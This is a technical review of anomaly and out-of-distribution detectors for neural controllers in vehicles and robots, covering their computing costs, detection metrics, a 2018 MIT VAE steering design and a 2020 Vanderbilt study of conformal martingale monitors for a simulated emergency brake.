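# Built-in detectors and separate monitors for anomalous inputs in neural controllers, and what each costs to run

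## What the two designs are and what each costs

A controller network is a neural network whose output drives a machine, either directly or through a perception step such as finding obstacles in an image. Cars, drones and robots use these networks because nobody knows how to write rules that turn camera images into steering or braking commands, but a network can learn to do this from examples. An anomalous input, meaning one unlike the training data, can make the network produce a badly wrong command, which may still look ordinary. Some anomalous inputs arise by chance, for instance in weather that the training images didn't include (researchers call these out-of-distribution inputs). Others come from an attacker who has altered the scene to mislead the network.

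Engineers guard against both by adding a detector that raises an alarm and triggers a fallback, such as stopping or switching to a simpler controller. They can build the detector into the controller network or run it as a second network beside it. The choice matters most on the small computers inside vehicles and robots, where the controller may already take up much of the memory and processor time.

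### A network that steers

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes NVIDIA's DAVE-2, also written DAVE-II, a controller that later researchers have often reused. It takes one image from a forward-facing camera and computes one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is negative for a left turn, positive for a right turn and zero for straight ahead. Five convolutional layers extract features, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and three more layers turn the features into the steering value. The network has about 250,000 parameters and ran at 30 frames per second. NVIDIA trained it only to bring the steering value close to a human driver's for the same image.

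That training doesn't produce a measure of confidence. When Bojarski and colleagues fed the network a picture of a forest with no road in it, the first two layers of features contained mostly noise. The remaining layers still convert whatever they receive into a steering value. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) tested their copy of DAVE-II in a driving simulator. It steered accurately in the conditions of its training scenes, but in heavier rain it steered wrongly and the simulated car hit a side wall.

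An image classifier's output probabilities are divided only among the classes it knows, so they may not show doubt when an image belongs to none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

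### One camera frame, three routes

A controller network with a built-in detector processes each frame once and produces both a steering command and an anomaly score. Software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, 2021) describes a network of this kind for a model car. Its last layer measures how far the frame's features lie from a learned prototype for each of ten steering ranges. The nearest prototype sets the steering, and a frame far from all ten counts as anomalous. The detector adds little computation, but it constrains the controller's design. This network can steer only in steps of 6 degrees, and an engineer who wanted to add such a detector to a finished controller would have to redesign and retrain the controller.

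A separate monitor, which many papers call an assurance monitor, is a second network that receives its own copy of the frame. It checks that copy for anomalies while the controller computes a steering command, and it has no access to the controller's features or output. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the monitor's work into preprocessing (such as shrinking the image), running the network, and post-processing its output into a score. Adding the monitor doesn't change the controller, and the monitor can run on hardware that a fault in the controller doesn't affect. But the monitor has to repeat the work of extracting features from the raw image.

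The feature-reading detector lies between these designs. The frame passes once through an unmodified controller network, and a small added model or formula scores the features of one or more layers. A common formula is the Mahalanobis distance. During set-up, an engineer records the features f of the training images and computes their mean μ for each class and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread and vary together. In operation, the score is the smallest value of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) over all classes, so a deviation raises the score more in directions where the training features varied little. The hardware monitor in *TERMon* (2026) uses a simpler check, testing in two clock cycles whether eight features stay within ranges recorded on clean inputs. The weakness of feature-reading detectors is that their quality is tightly coupled to the network whose layers they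 read, as Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) note in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*.

### The variational autoencoder and its two scores

Many separate monitors are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE's encoder takes an image and computes a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for each of a small number of latent variables. The decoder draws a value from each curve and tries to rebuild the image from those values. One monitor that Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran tested compressed a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into 36 latent variables. These are too few to copy the image directly, so the network has to use whatever the training images have in common.

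Training balances two demands. The rebuilt image should match the original, and each bell curve should stay close to the standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure from the standard curve. For one latent variable it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and the total is the sum over all latent variables. A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes nothing; one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 contributes about 2.3.

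Either demand can serve as an anomaly score once the VAE has learned from normal data only. Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018) describe both scores in *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, where they looked for multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans without training on any lesions. The first score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the input and its rebuilt copy. A VAE that has seen only dry roads should rebuild a rainy one badly. The second is the KL divergence, used because unusual images are expected to produce unusual latent variables. The scores can disagree because a VAE with too much capacity in its latent variables may rebuild an anomalous image quite well, in which case only the latent variables indicate the anomaly.

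A normal image scores above zero on the KL divergence, because a latent variable that kept the standard bell curve for every image would carry no information about any of them. Designers therefore set the threshold by running the encoder on a held-out set of normal images and seeing what scores are usual. Neither score is guaranteed to rise on strange inputs. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that generative models, which include VAEs, can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training data.

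A practical advantage of the KL score is that it needs only the encoder. The decoder is usually a mirror image of the encoder, so leaving it out removes roughly half of the network's computation, but this doesn't necessarily make the whole detector faster. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured 2.49 GB of memory for their encoder-only detector and 3.6 GB for a VAE that rebuilt the image, yet the encoder-only detector took 74 ms per frame and the VAE took 53 ms. Much of the encoder-only detector's time went into the statistics computed after the encoder. With all 30 latent variables in the score, it needed nearly 400 ms, which they reduced to 74 ms by keeping only the five most informative variables.

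### Time, memory and energy

The controller needs time Tc per frame, and the monitor needs Tm. If both run in sequence on one processor, the pair takes Tc + Tm. If each has its own processor and they start together, the pair takes max(Tc, Tm), the longer of the two times. With Tc = 40 ms and Tm = 50 ms, the pair takes 90 ms in sequence and 50 ms in parallel. A built-in detector has only one running time, and how much time it saves depends on which of these figures it is compared with. The 62.8% saving that Burruss and colleagues report for their single network, for example, is relative to the sum.

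Both formulas give the time until the command and the verdict are both ready, but a vehicle doesn't have to wait for both. If the steering command goes out as soon as the controller has finished, the monitor delays it only through contention, which is the time the controller loses because the monitor is using the same processor, memory or data connection. In the example with two processors, the command leaves after 40 ms and the verdict follows 10 ms later, so the car briefly acts on an unchecked command. On a single processor, the order of execution determines which result comes late. Yuhas and Easwaran ran into this problem with a braking network and a detector on one graphics processor.

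The second processor can be an ordinary CPU. The driving monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) has only about 35,000 parameters and ran faster on a CPU than on a graphics processor, because starting a job on the graphics processor took more time than parallel computation saved. A monitor that small can leave the graphics processor to the controller, though the two may still compete for memory.

Response time is the time from the arrival of an input to the result, including any wait for a busy processor. It has to stay below a deadline, the latest moment at which the result is still useful to the control loop. Ramakrishna and colleagues give 50 to 100 ms as the typical interval between control steps in autonomous machines. The 90 ms sequence from the example fits into a 100 ms period, but with a 50 ms period frames arrive faster than the processor can clear them, so a backlog builds up and each result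 is more out of date than the one before. The slowest runs have to meet the deadline too, so the mean response time is not enough to judge a design. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a mean of 4.98 ms on an embedded NVIDIA board, with 5% of runs above 6.52 ms and a maximum of 8.92 ms. This spread doesn't matter for a train door that takes seconds to close, but a control loop with an 8 ms deadline would occasionally miss it.

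Utilisation is the share of each control period during which the processor is busy. With a 100 ms period, the sequential pair uses 90% of one processor's time. Split across two processors, the pair uses 40% of one and 50% of the other. Utilisation matters even when the system meets every deadline, because other software on the same computer also needs processor time.

Memory limits are harder to work around than time limits, because a monitor that runs on every frame normally needs its parameters and working data to stay loaded alongside the controller's. The gigabyte figures above come from a desktop machine and would differ on other hardware. For scale, the Jetson Nano board on which Yuhas and Easwaran ran their braking system has 2 GB of memory in total.

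Researchers rarely report how much energy these detectors use. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) does so for a detector of faulty machine sounds, listing latency, power and energy per sample separately. It projects a total draw of 1.93 W for its autoencoder on a single Loihi 2 chip, a processor modelled on nerve cells, with inputs arriving over a network cable. Of that, 1.78 W is static power, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing. If other hardware behaves similarly, a dedicated processor for the monitor would use most of its energy just by being switched on, and running the monitor on fewer frames would save little.

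### From a strange scene to a reaction

A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 m before it can react if its detector takes 1 s, and about 2.8 m if the detector takes 0.1 s. Yuhas and colleagues use these figures to show why a detector's speed matters. Computing time is only part of the wait. When the scene changes, the camera first has to take its next frame, which the detector then has to process. Many detectors also gather evidence over several frames before they raise the alarm, because single frames are noisy. After the alarm, the fallback needs time to take effect. Detection delay in the strict sense runs from the first anomalous input to the alarm, so it includes computing and gathering evidence but not the wait for a frame or the time the fallback needs.

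Suppose the camera delivers ten frames per second, the detector takes 90 ms to process each frame, and the alarm requires five anomalous frames in a row. The first anomalous frame arrives within 100 ms, during which the car travels up to 2.8 m. The next four frames add 400 ms, or 11.1 m, and processing the last one adds 90 ms, or 2.5 m. The car therefore travels up to 16.4 m before the fallback begins. Giving the monitor its own processor cuts the processing time from 90 ms to 50 ms and shortens this distance by 1.1 m. Requiring four anomalous frames instead of five shortens it by 2.8 m.

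In measured systems, too, waiting for frames delays the alarm more than computation does. The 74 ms detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues raised its alarm on average 12.6 frames after the change, or nearly a full second at 13 frames per second. Their image-rebuilding VAE took 53 ms per frame but needed about 13 frames. That extra wait is about 30 ms, more than the 21 ms difference in computation, so the 74 ms detector gave its warning no later. Yuhas and colleagues chose a window of 20 frames at 20 frames per second, so each verdict draws on the past second.

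### Counting right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a normal input, and a miss is an anomalous input that raises no alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: true alarms divided by all alarms. Recall is the share of anomalous inputs that raise an alarm: true alarms divided by true alarms plus misses. (Ramakrishna and colleagues define both correctly in words but print the two formulas the wrong way round, so their separate precision and recall figures call for some care.)

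Changing a detector's threshold can trade misses for false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of anomalous inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold, then measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

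A monitor can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. On simulated cases of cars cutting in on a highway, the original monitor in *EvoEye* reached an AUROC of 0.87. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe moments, its recall was 47% and its precision about 20%, so four alarms in five were false. These figures imply that only about 2 or 3% of the test moments were dangerous, so false alarms from the many safe moments outnumbered correct alarms from the few dangerous ones. Anomalous inputs are probably rarer still on a real road. A camera running at ten frames per second delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 1,800 wrong flags in an hour of ordinary driving. This is why monitors often gather evidence over several frames, even though the car travels farther before they raise an alarm. Precision measured on a test set that is half anomalous will also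 not carry over to the road, where anomalies are much rarer.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All these metrics depend on what counts as an anomaly worth catching. A detector can be good at recognizing inputs unlike the training data but poor at recognizing inputs the controller will get wrong, or the reverse. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that safety depends on catching the inputs the controller will get wrong. They used known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, then counted how many of an image classifier's errors it would catch. In most of the 54 combinations of image sets and networks they tested, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images.

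When the researchers brightened their test images moderately, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would therefore discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. According to Guérin and colleagues, low recall on errors makes the whole system less safe, while low precision makes it less available because it rejects correct answers it could have used.

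In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added mild random noise to images for a network that finds runways during aircraft landing. The network erred on 32% of them. A monitor that checked simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, caught all the errors but rejected practically every image, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. Whether that is a fault depends on how often such noise occurs and how much is lost by using the fallback. Judging a monitor for a steering network also requires deciding how many degrees of error count as a failure, because the network's output is continuous.

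A detector's design limits what its output can show. A separate monitor has no access to the controller's computation, so on its own it can measure only how unfamiliar an input is. A feature-reading detector measures whether the controller's features are unusual. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Dario and colleagues observe that when a feature-reading detector raises an alarm, the cause could be either a strange input or the network's mishandling of an ordinary one. They conclude that such detectors should be evaluated against the controller's errors.

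A monitor can be good at detecting faults in a network but poor at detecting unusual inputs. The range check in *TERMon* flagged, on average, 88% of the network's runs when harmful faults had corrupted the stored weights, but at a strict false-alarm setting it missed most unfamiliar inputs and successful attacks. The vehicle architecture in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) accordingly uses two monitors. One checks whether the vehicle's behaviour is correct, and the other looks for scenes outside those covered in development and testing. An alarm from either can trigger the fallback.

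## A driving network that also judges its own input (MIT, 2018)

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained one latent variable of a VAE to be a car's steering command. The same network produces both the command and a score for how unfamiliar the camera image is, which makes it the plainest form of built-in detector. The design lost some steering accuracy, and the detection probably takes far more computation than steering does.

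### Steering as a latent variable

The encoder closely follows an ordinary steering network like DAVE-2. It takes one colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, and computes a mean and a standard deviation for each of 25 latent variables. A decoder that mirrors the encoder rebuilds the image from all 25. Amini and colleagues also tried 15, 50, 100 and 400, and kept 25 because that version fitted the data best while still producing realistic images.

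Unlike an ordinary VAE, this one has a latent variable whose meaning was chosen in advance. It represents the curvature of the car's path, the same steering value that DAVE-2 computes. The researchers calculated the correct value for each training image by dividing the car's measured rate of turn by its speed. The other 24 variables could encode whatever else helped the decoder. When the researchers changed one variable at a time, some altered the lane markings in the decoded images, while others altered the weather or the surrounding vehicles.

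Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.033 · L_steer + 0.1 · L_image + 0.001 · L_KL

L_steer is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual curvature. L_image is the absolute difference between an image and its rebuilt copy, averaged over the images. L_KL is the usual KL divergence. The researchers chose the weights so that no single loss dominated the others. A larger weight doesn't mean a more important goal, because the losses have different units and sizes.

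### Twenty rebuilt images per frame

The novelty score also uses the rebuilt image, but in a more elaborate way than a plain reconstruction error. For each frame, the software goes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes the 25 means and standard deviations.
2. The software draws a random value from each of the 25 bell curves, and the decoder turns the values into an image. This happens 20 times, which gives 20 slightly different images.
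3. For each pixel p, the software computes the mean m and the variance s² of the 20 decoded values.
4. It takes the absolute difference between the real pixel x and the mean m, and divides it by the standard deviation s.
5. It averages the result over all pixels, so the score is D = average over p of |x − m| / s.

A frame counts as novel if D exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores of the training images.

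Dividing by the standard deviation, s, in the fourth step gives less weight to errors in details that the network can't reproduce reliably. Suppose the rebuilt image is wrong by 30 brightness levels at two pixels. If the 20 images have a standard deviation of 15 levels at one pixel and 3 at the other, the errors contribute 2 and 10 to the average. Amini and colleagues found the most variation around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road, details that the network's 25 variables have little room to encode. But where the 20 images are almost identical, s is close to zero, and a small error can dominate the whole score.

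### Night frames and faulty cameras

The researchers collected the data by driving a Toyota Prius around Boston for about 4 hours. They used three quarters of the recording for training and one quarter for testing. They kept only stretches in which the car held its lane. They also added images from cameras about 60 cm to the left and right of the main one, and corrected the steering values for those images to bring the car back to the centre.

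To test the detector, the researchers trained the network on daytime driving and then fed it frames recorded at night. The detector flagged 97% of the night frames and 100% of the frames from sensor malfunctions, in which the camera had set the white balance incorrectly.

The threshold is set to flag about 5% of the training frames. The rate on new daytime frames could be higher, since a network usually rebuilds its training images better than new ones, but Amini and colleagues don't report it. The two kinds of anomaly they tested, darkness and a wrong white balance, were also easy to detect because they change the entire image. A simple check of brightness and colour might have caught many of the same frames. An unfamiliar obstacle on a sunlit road would be a harder test.

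The network's uncertainty also appears to rise with its steering errors. The mean uncertainty was 0.00093 for the images with the best steering predictions and 0.017 for those with the worst, about 18 times as high. It also rose on sharp turns, which were rare in the training data. However, comparing the extremes doesn't show how many bad commands an alarm would catch, and the researchers didn't test one for that purpose.

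### The price in steering accuracy

Amini and colleagues compared their VAE with a plain steering network of nearly the same architecture. Steering losses were almost equal on the training data, but on validation data the VAE's loss was about 4.4 and the plain network's 3.8. The researchers report this as a 14% increase, although it is about 16% relative to 3.8, and equate it to a mean error of 1.4 degrees in steering wheel angle. It is unclear from their wording whether 1.4 degrees is the added error or the total.

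The researchers regard the two networks as roughly equal in accuracy, which seems fair for recorded images but is less certain on the road. They report no drive in which the VAE steered, and they note that steering networks with a memory of earlier frames do well on test data yet consistently drift off the road when they control a real car.

Later work suggests that adding a second task doesn't have to make control worse. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) describes a driving network trained to predict both the car's path and the risk of a collision. Its path error was 1.209 m, against 1.208 m for a version trained for the same number of steps without the risk task. This result may not carry over to a VAE, because estimating risk differs from scoring novelty and doesn't require the network to rebuild images.

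The order of training matters too. The driving network in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) learns to estimate its uncertainty in stages, because two of its training goals conflict. One pulls the features of a degraded image towards those of the clean image, while the other raises the uncertainty at the same places. The robot controller in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this conflict. Its designers train the controller, freeze it, and only then train a small uncertainty output, so the robot's actions can't get worse. This makes the design close to a feature-reading detector.

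### The price in computation

Steering needs only the encoder, while detection also needs 20 passes through the decoder. The layer sizes that Amini and colleagues list imply about 28 million multiplications for one pass through the encoder. If the mirrored decoder needs about as many, the 20 decoded images add about 560 million, so detection takes roughly 20 times as much arithmetic as steering. A separate monitor that reconstructed each input image once would need far less. The deep-RBF network, another single-network design, has no decoder.

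Even if the car steers without waiting for the 20 images, the decoder occupies the processor that has to encode the next frame, which arrives 33 ms later at 30 frames per second. Amini and colleagues object to Monte Carlo dropout, an older method of estimating uncertainty, because it runs the network repeatedly, which many hardware platforms can't do in real time. They say they implemented a real-time version of their own method with 20 samples, but they don't report its run time, memory use or processor load.

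*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) does report timings for a closely related design, a VAE trained jointly with a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle for a simulated emergency brake. The VAE and the distance network share their convolutional layers. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the braking system's own networks took about 4 ms per frame. The detector took 19 ms with 5 samples, 38 ms with 10 and 76.5 ms with 20. The control period was 50 ms, so the detector was too slow with 20 samples, although the paper describes all these times as much smaller than the period.

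Extra samples helped little in that experiment. With 5, 10 or 20 samples, the detector caught the attack in all 100 manipulated runs and raised no false alarms in 100 normal ones. The average delay was shortest with 5 samples, at one frame. These attacks produced very clear scores, and subtler anomalies might need more samples.

In a follow-up paper, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) measured 12, 21 and 43 ms for the same numbers of samples on another desktop. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of samples because they ran the model once for each one. Software for the MIT network could run the encoder once and decode all 20 samples as a batch. This would take less than 20 times as long as processing one sample on a graphics processor with spare capacity, but a small embedded processor has less spare capacity.

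### Novelty scores inside learned world models

The 2018 design is now mostly of historical interest. Two of the original researchers worked on *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024), which again joins a VAE to a steering controller, but to make the controller easier to interpret. Much of the recent work on built-in novelty scores instead uses world models, which are networks that learn to predict the machine's next observation from its past observations and the action it takes. In the Dreamer family of learning methods, the controller is trained on these predictions. In operation, it chooses actions based on the world model's latent state, so most of the network that a detector needs is already running.

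At each step the world model can form two probability distributions for the latent state z. The first, p(z | h), uses only the history h, and the second, p(z | h, x), also uses the current image x. The KL divergence between them, which researchers call surprise, measures how much the image departs from the prediction. Computing it doesn't require decoding any images.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, turned surprise into an alarm that needs no hand-set threshold. They run the model again with an empty history h₀ and flag a frame when

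KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate with the image alone than with no information. The rule therefore raises an alarm when the history worsens the model's estimate by more than the image alone improves it.

In unchanged video games and robot simulations, this rule wrongly flagged at most 1% of frames. Its ability to detect changes varied widely, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more for several altered games but only about 0.51 for a simulated four-legged robot with altered damping. Judging by the reported speed-ups, the rule ran about 11.5 times as fast as a variant that decoded and compared images, which supports the suspicion that decoding is the slow part of the MIT design.

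This kind of score depends on what the controller saw in training. In one simple game, the agent always walked through a door from left to right and had no reason to look back. When the researchers started it on the other side, it flagged the unfamiliar view of the door, although the door itself had not changed. Training from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

The world model can also supply a fallback. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a simulated driving agent could ignore a badly corrupted camera image and act on its predicted state instead. When the agent had several sensors, it ignored the ones that raised the surprise. With either method, the agent maintained its driving performance better than the unmodified agent did under most of the simulated faults. The predicted state drifts from the real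 one while the agent ignores its camera, so the agent can only do this briefly.

Fewer tests have been run on real machines. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had a 600 g quadcopter's world model continually predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. The error peaked when they hit the drone with a broomstick. They give no detection rates or run times. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), they used a similar score on a model car and triggered retraining when the score moved more than three standard deviations from its running mean. Each full comparison covers 15 steps, or 0.75 s at the car's 20 steps per second. When they put socks on the rear wheels, the car began to spin in corners and its reward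 fell by about 20%, but the score barely moved. The prediction error for the car's rate of turn jumped, but averaging it with the errors for other measurements hid the jump. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) partly separates such signals by using one threshold for changes in the estimated dynamics and another for prediction errors.

Some researchers feed the score into a safety filter, which overrides risky actions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) steered a robot arm away from situations in which its world model was uncertain, and set the uncertainty threshold from calibration data. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) becomes more cautious as the gap between predicted and observed latent states grows. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) warns that calibration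 alone guarantees neither detection nor physical safety, because a controller can lead the machine into states that the calibration data don't represent.

It is also unclear how much a detector gains from access to the controller's latent space. Cai and colleagues found no significant improvement from including the distance estimate in their VAE. Weighting each pixel's error by its influence on that estimate worked better. For distances missing from the training data, the detector then missed 2 or 3 runs out of 50, down from between 11 and 14, but it raised 3 or 4 false alarms in 50 normal runs, up from none.

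In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used two trained driving networks to test whether a monitor needs a network's internal features to predict its errors. For a network that maps lanes, the best novelty score from the internal features predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.729. A small model trained to recognise errors from those features reached 0.780, but one given only the finished lane map reached 0.825. For a network that plans the car's path, the internal features gave 0.868, while the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path gave 0.924. Adding the internal features to these other inputs brought no statistically clear gain for either network. A monitor outside the controller could therefore predict these errors just as well, provided it receives the controller's output rather than only the camera image.

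## Separate monitors beside a simulated braking system (Vanderbilt, 2020)

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tests two separate monitors for an automatic emergency brake in the CARLA driving simulator. Both receive only the camera image. One is a VAE that takes up to 75 ms per frame, and the other is a smaller network that takes about 2 ms. They still raise alarms at similar times, because most of the delay comes from waiting for more frames.

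### The brake and its two monitors

In the braking system, a perception network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a controller turns this distance and the car's speed into a braking force. The car should stop 1 to 3 m behind a stationary car. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. On test images with rain in the same range, its estimates were off by 0.56 m on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the one in front. Rain in this simulation changes the image but not the grip of the tyres, so the wet road itself can't cause a crash.

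The VAE monitor learned from the same 8,160 images. For each frame, its decoder rebuilds the image N times, each from a new random draw of the latent variables. The squared difference between the original frame and each rebuilt image is a score, so each frame gets N scores. The MIT network also sampled several images per frame, but combined them into a single score.

The other monitor uses deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), a method that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. It has no decoder. A network φ turns each image x into a point, and training pulls the points of all n training images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

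(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights.

The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². To place all normal images close together, the network has to rely on features they share, so an image without those features should be farther from the centre.

The network could also bring the distances to zero by outputting c for every image, which would make the score useless. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They guard against it by fixing c before training, as the untrained network's average output, and by leaving out bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs. With bias terms, a layer could ignore the image. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's weaknesses, and argues that the centre should be optimised rather than set by a rule of thumb.

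### From a score to a p-value

Neither score has a natural scale. Conformal anomaly detection provides one by comparing each new image's score with the scores of a calibration set of normal images that the monitor didn't train on. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 images for this set. A new image's p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own, so a small p-value means the image is unusual.

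Suppose nine calibration images have scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 11. A new frame scores 7. Two calibration scores are at least as high, so p = 2/9 ≈ 0.22. For a frame that scores 20, p = 0.

The usual formula adds 1 to both the count and the total, as Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) do in *CODiT*. The two p-values then become 3/10 and 1/10. The added 1 stands for the new frame. A normal frame is as likely as any of the other nine to have the highest of the ten scores, so it should get a p-value of 0.1 one time in ten. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the 1. With 2,040 calibration images, this hardly changes most p-values, but a normal frame gets p = 0 about once in 2,041 frames, or every 102 s at 20 frames per second. Their next step divides by a power of p, so their software presumably replaces zeros with a small number.

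### From p-values to an alarm

To avoid frequent false alarms from single frames, the monitors combine several p-values into a martingale, a measure of evidence that works like a gambler's capital in a fair game.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that p-values will be small. After each p-value, the capital is multiplied by ε · p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. For normal inputs, all p-values between 0 and 1 should be equally likely. The average factor is then exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Four p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the capital from 1 to 625.

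Since nobody knows the best ε in advance, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

This formula comes from earlier work on testing whether data arrive in random order. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) applied it to 9,298 images of handwritten digits. When the images were shuffled, the capital ended at about 0.01. In the original order, where the later images differ from the earlier ones, it reached 20 billion.

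Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. Because M varies so widely, Cai and Koutsoukos use its logarithm, which is about −1.6 in the first case and 19 in the second.

The SVDD monitor computes one p-value per frame and combines those of the last N frames. It raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold τ. The VAE monitor combines the N p-values from a single frame, then accumulates the results over time with a procedure known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

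Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ).

The constant δ lowers the sum S during normal driving, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds τ. One tested setting used N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If every rebuilt image had a p-value of 0.01, each frame would add 19 − 6 = 13 to S, which would reach τ in about 12 frames, or 0.6 s.

### How far the false-alarm guarantee holds

For a single frame, the standard p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower if the frame and the calibration images are independent draws from the same distribution. This is guaranteed even for a poor network, although such a network misses anomalies.

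Ville's inequality gives the corresponding bound for a whole stream. In a fair game, the probability that a gambler's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long the run, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes for its own software. The inequality requires the game to be fair at every step, and neither Vanderbilt monitor meets this condition.

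One departure comes from using the same calibration set for every frame. In the example with nine calibration images, a normal frame has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring higher than all of them. If one frame does, the calibration scores are probably a little low, and the chance for the next frame rises to 2 in 11. Kuang and Xia (2026) derive the general rule in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. With n calibration scores, the score of frame t lands in a given gap between them with probability (1 + k)/(n + t), where k is the number of earlier frames whose scores landed in the same gap. Bets based on these corrected probabilities are fair again.

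Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so one slightly unusual object produces a run of small p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the capital would grow continuously even in normal driving, so they restrict it to a short window. They assume that frames within the window differ mainly by random noise. The p-values from the VAE's N rebuilt images don't amount to N separate pieces of evidence, though Cai and Koutsoukos argue that they are independent. All N images come from the same frame, and if that frame is hard to rebuild, all N p-values will be small.

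The paper's results suggest that the departure matters. With a window of 20 frames and a threshold of 16, the SVDD monitor raised one false alarm in 108 normal runs. If the logarithm is the natural one and the p-values had been independent and uniform, each window would have had at most an e⁻¹⁶ (about 1 in 9 million) chance of crossing the threshold. At about 140 frames per run, the chance of any false alarm in the 108 runs would have been about 1 in 600. Correlated frames probably caused the alarm, although a single p-value of 0 could also have done so. The false-alarm rates of these monitors therefore have to be measured in tests.

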